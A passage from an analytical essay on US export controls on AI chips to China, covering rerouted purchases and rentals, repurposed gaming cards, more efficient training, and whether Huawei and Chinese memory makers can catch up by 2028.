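Chip buying has moved between countries much as pressing lines did, and more cheaply, because buyers only have to move an order. Once the 2023 rules covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, demand shifted to independent cloud companies in Southeast Asia. In late 2025, for example, an Indonesian telecoms company bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips, mainly for an AI company in Shanghai to use. BIS did not add Indonesia and four other countries to its licensing rules until November 2026.

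Each of these rules came after the trade had already moved. It could move next to countries where some of it already exists. C4ADS, for instance, found traders sending restricted chips through India, and the Chinese company Tencent was reported in 2025 to be the main user of thousands of Blackwell chips in a data centre in Osaka. Neither India nor Japan is among the five.

Renters have fewer places to go than buyers, because the November control on data centres applies everywhere outside the United States. McGuire, the former White House official, expects renters to move to American data centres. Disc regulators would have found this strange, like closing plants in Bulgaria while letting plants at home press discs for the same customers.

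The smuggling estimates don't show how much of this movement the controls caused. Singapore and Malaysia were attractive places to build data centres anyway, because both had good cable connections and Malaysia had cheap land and power. A count of chips arriving in Johor includes those for American cloud companies as well as Chinese ones.

### Gaming cards and efficient models

The consumer graphics card is the closest equivalent to the disc writer. Both are retail products that millions of people own for lawful reasons, and both can do on a small scale what the controlled equipment does. Nvidia's RTX 4090, sold to video gamers since 2022, has about a third of an H100's TPP. BIS restricted it in October 2023, and Nvidia responded with a slightly slower model for China. Chinese workshops soon began moving the processors from gaming cards to boards that fit into servers, in some cases with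 twice the original 24 gigabytes of memory.

Two ordinary gaming cards could run a fairly large model. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 35 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per weight, and the two cards have 48 gigabytes of memory between them. Training a leading model on such cards is much harder, because they have no fast direct connection between them and would spend much of their time waiting for data. A registry of AI chips could therefore leave out gaming cards and lose little information about large training projects, but it would miss many of the machines able to run a stolen model.

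Developers can also train models with fewer operations. Meta used about 30.8 million chip-hours on H100s to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which it released in July 2024. Five months later DeepSeek released V3, which it reported training with about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 that Nvidia had modified for China. V3 did about as well as the Llama model or better on common tests. Research in 2026 also indicated that developers can spread the training of a sizeable model over many separate sites, which makes a limit on each site easier to avoid.

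Efficiency doesn't close the gap by itself, because companies with more chips can use the same methods. Epoch AI notes, for example, that techniques that let Huawei manage with slower memory would help Nvidia's customers too. But each year, better methods also reduce the number of chips needed for a particular capability, such as help with designing a weapon. A government worried about that capability gets little comfort from its own companies' lead.

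### Does control last, or speed up the substitute?

One argument that control will last is that chip factories are hard to copy. Ukrainian pirates moved their disc production lines across a border within a year. China has spent many years and a great deal of public money on its chip industry, yet SMIC's best mass-production process still fits only about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC process Nvidia is moving to. Huawei's main chip of 2025 reportedly used processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, so much of Huawei's apparent progress came from foreign parts the controls were supposed to block. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as its Chinese suppliers could provide, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power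 as Nvidia.

This account doesn't explain why Chinese developers remain close to the leaders with so little domestic hardware. Rentals, smuggling and efficient methods presumably make up much of the difference, and a count of Huawei's chips leaves them out. The case also depends on comparing Huawei with Nvidia. In Epoch AI's optimistic calculation for 2030, which assumes a very large expansion of Chinese memory production, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s. That would be at most 18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028, but between half and four-fifths of what Nvidia is making in 2026. If the danger comes from reaching a fixed amount of computing power, the controls would have delayed it by a few years.

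Others argue that the controls create a competitor to Nvidia. A Chinese company that can't rely on Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, and its orders pay for Huawei's next chip. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the company's share of the Chinese market had dropped to zero, while Huawei's expected revenue was rising fast. According to Epoch AI, the controls also help Huawei improve its software, which has been one of its main weaknesses. When Chinese AI companies have to use Ascend chips, their engineers find faults, Huawei fixes them, and the chips become easier for the next customer to use. Chinese companies may also be more willing than American ones to tell a chip maker how their models work. Chinese memory makers could benefit in the same way. According to SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch AI uses, CXMT, the largest of them, could go from 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of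 2025 to 100,000 in 2028.

It is hard to tell how much of this would have happened anyway. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the AI chip controls. In 2025 its regulators also discouraged companies from buying chips that Nvidia was allowed to sell them, so Beijing caused some of Nvidia's loss of market share. Chinese developers have also been less willing to switch than the argument implies. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia. DePue later found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in DeepSeek's V4 models.

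The January 2026 easing probably didn't test the argument that controls drive Chinese buyers to Huawei. If it is right, a supply of lawful H200s should have drawn some buyers back. But few, if any, of the approved chips seem to have shipped, so Huawei never had to compete with them at scale.

The evidence favours control lasting through 2028, mainly because Huawei can't get enough good memory. Forecasts for later years depend on whether CXMT meets its targets and how many usable memory stacks it gets from each wafer, a figure companies tend to keep secret.
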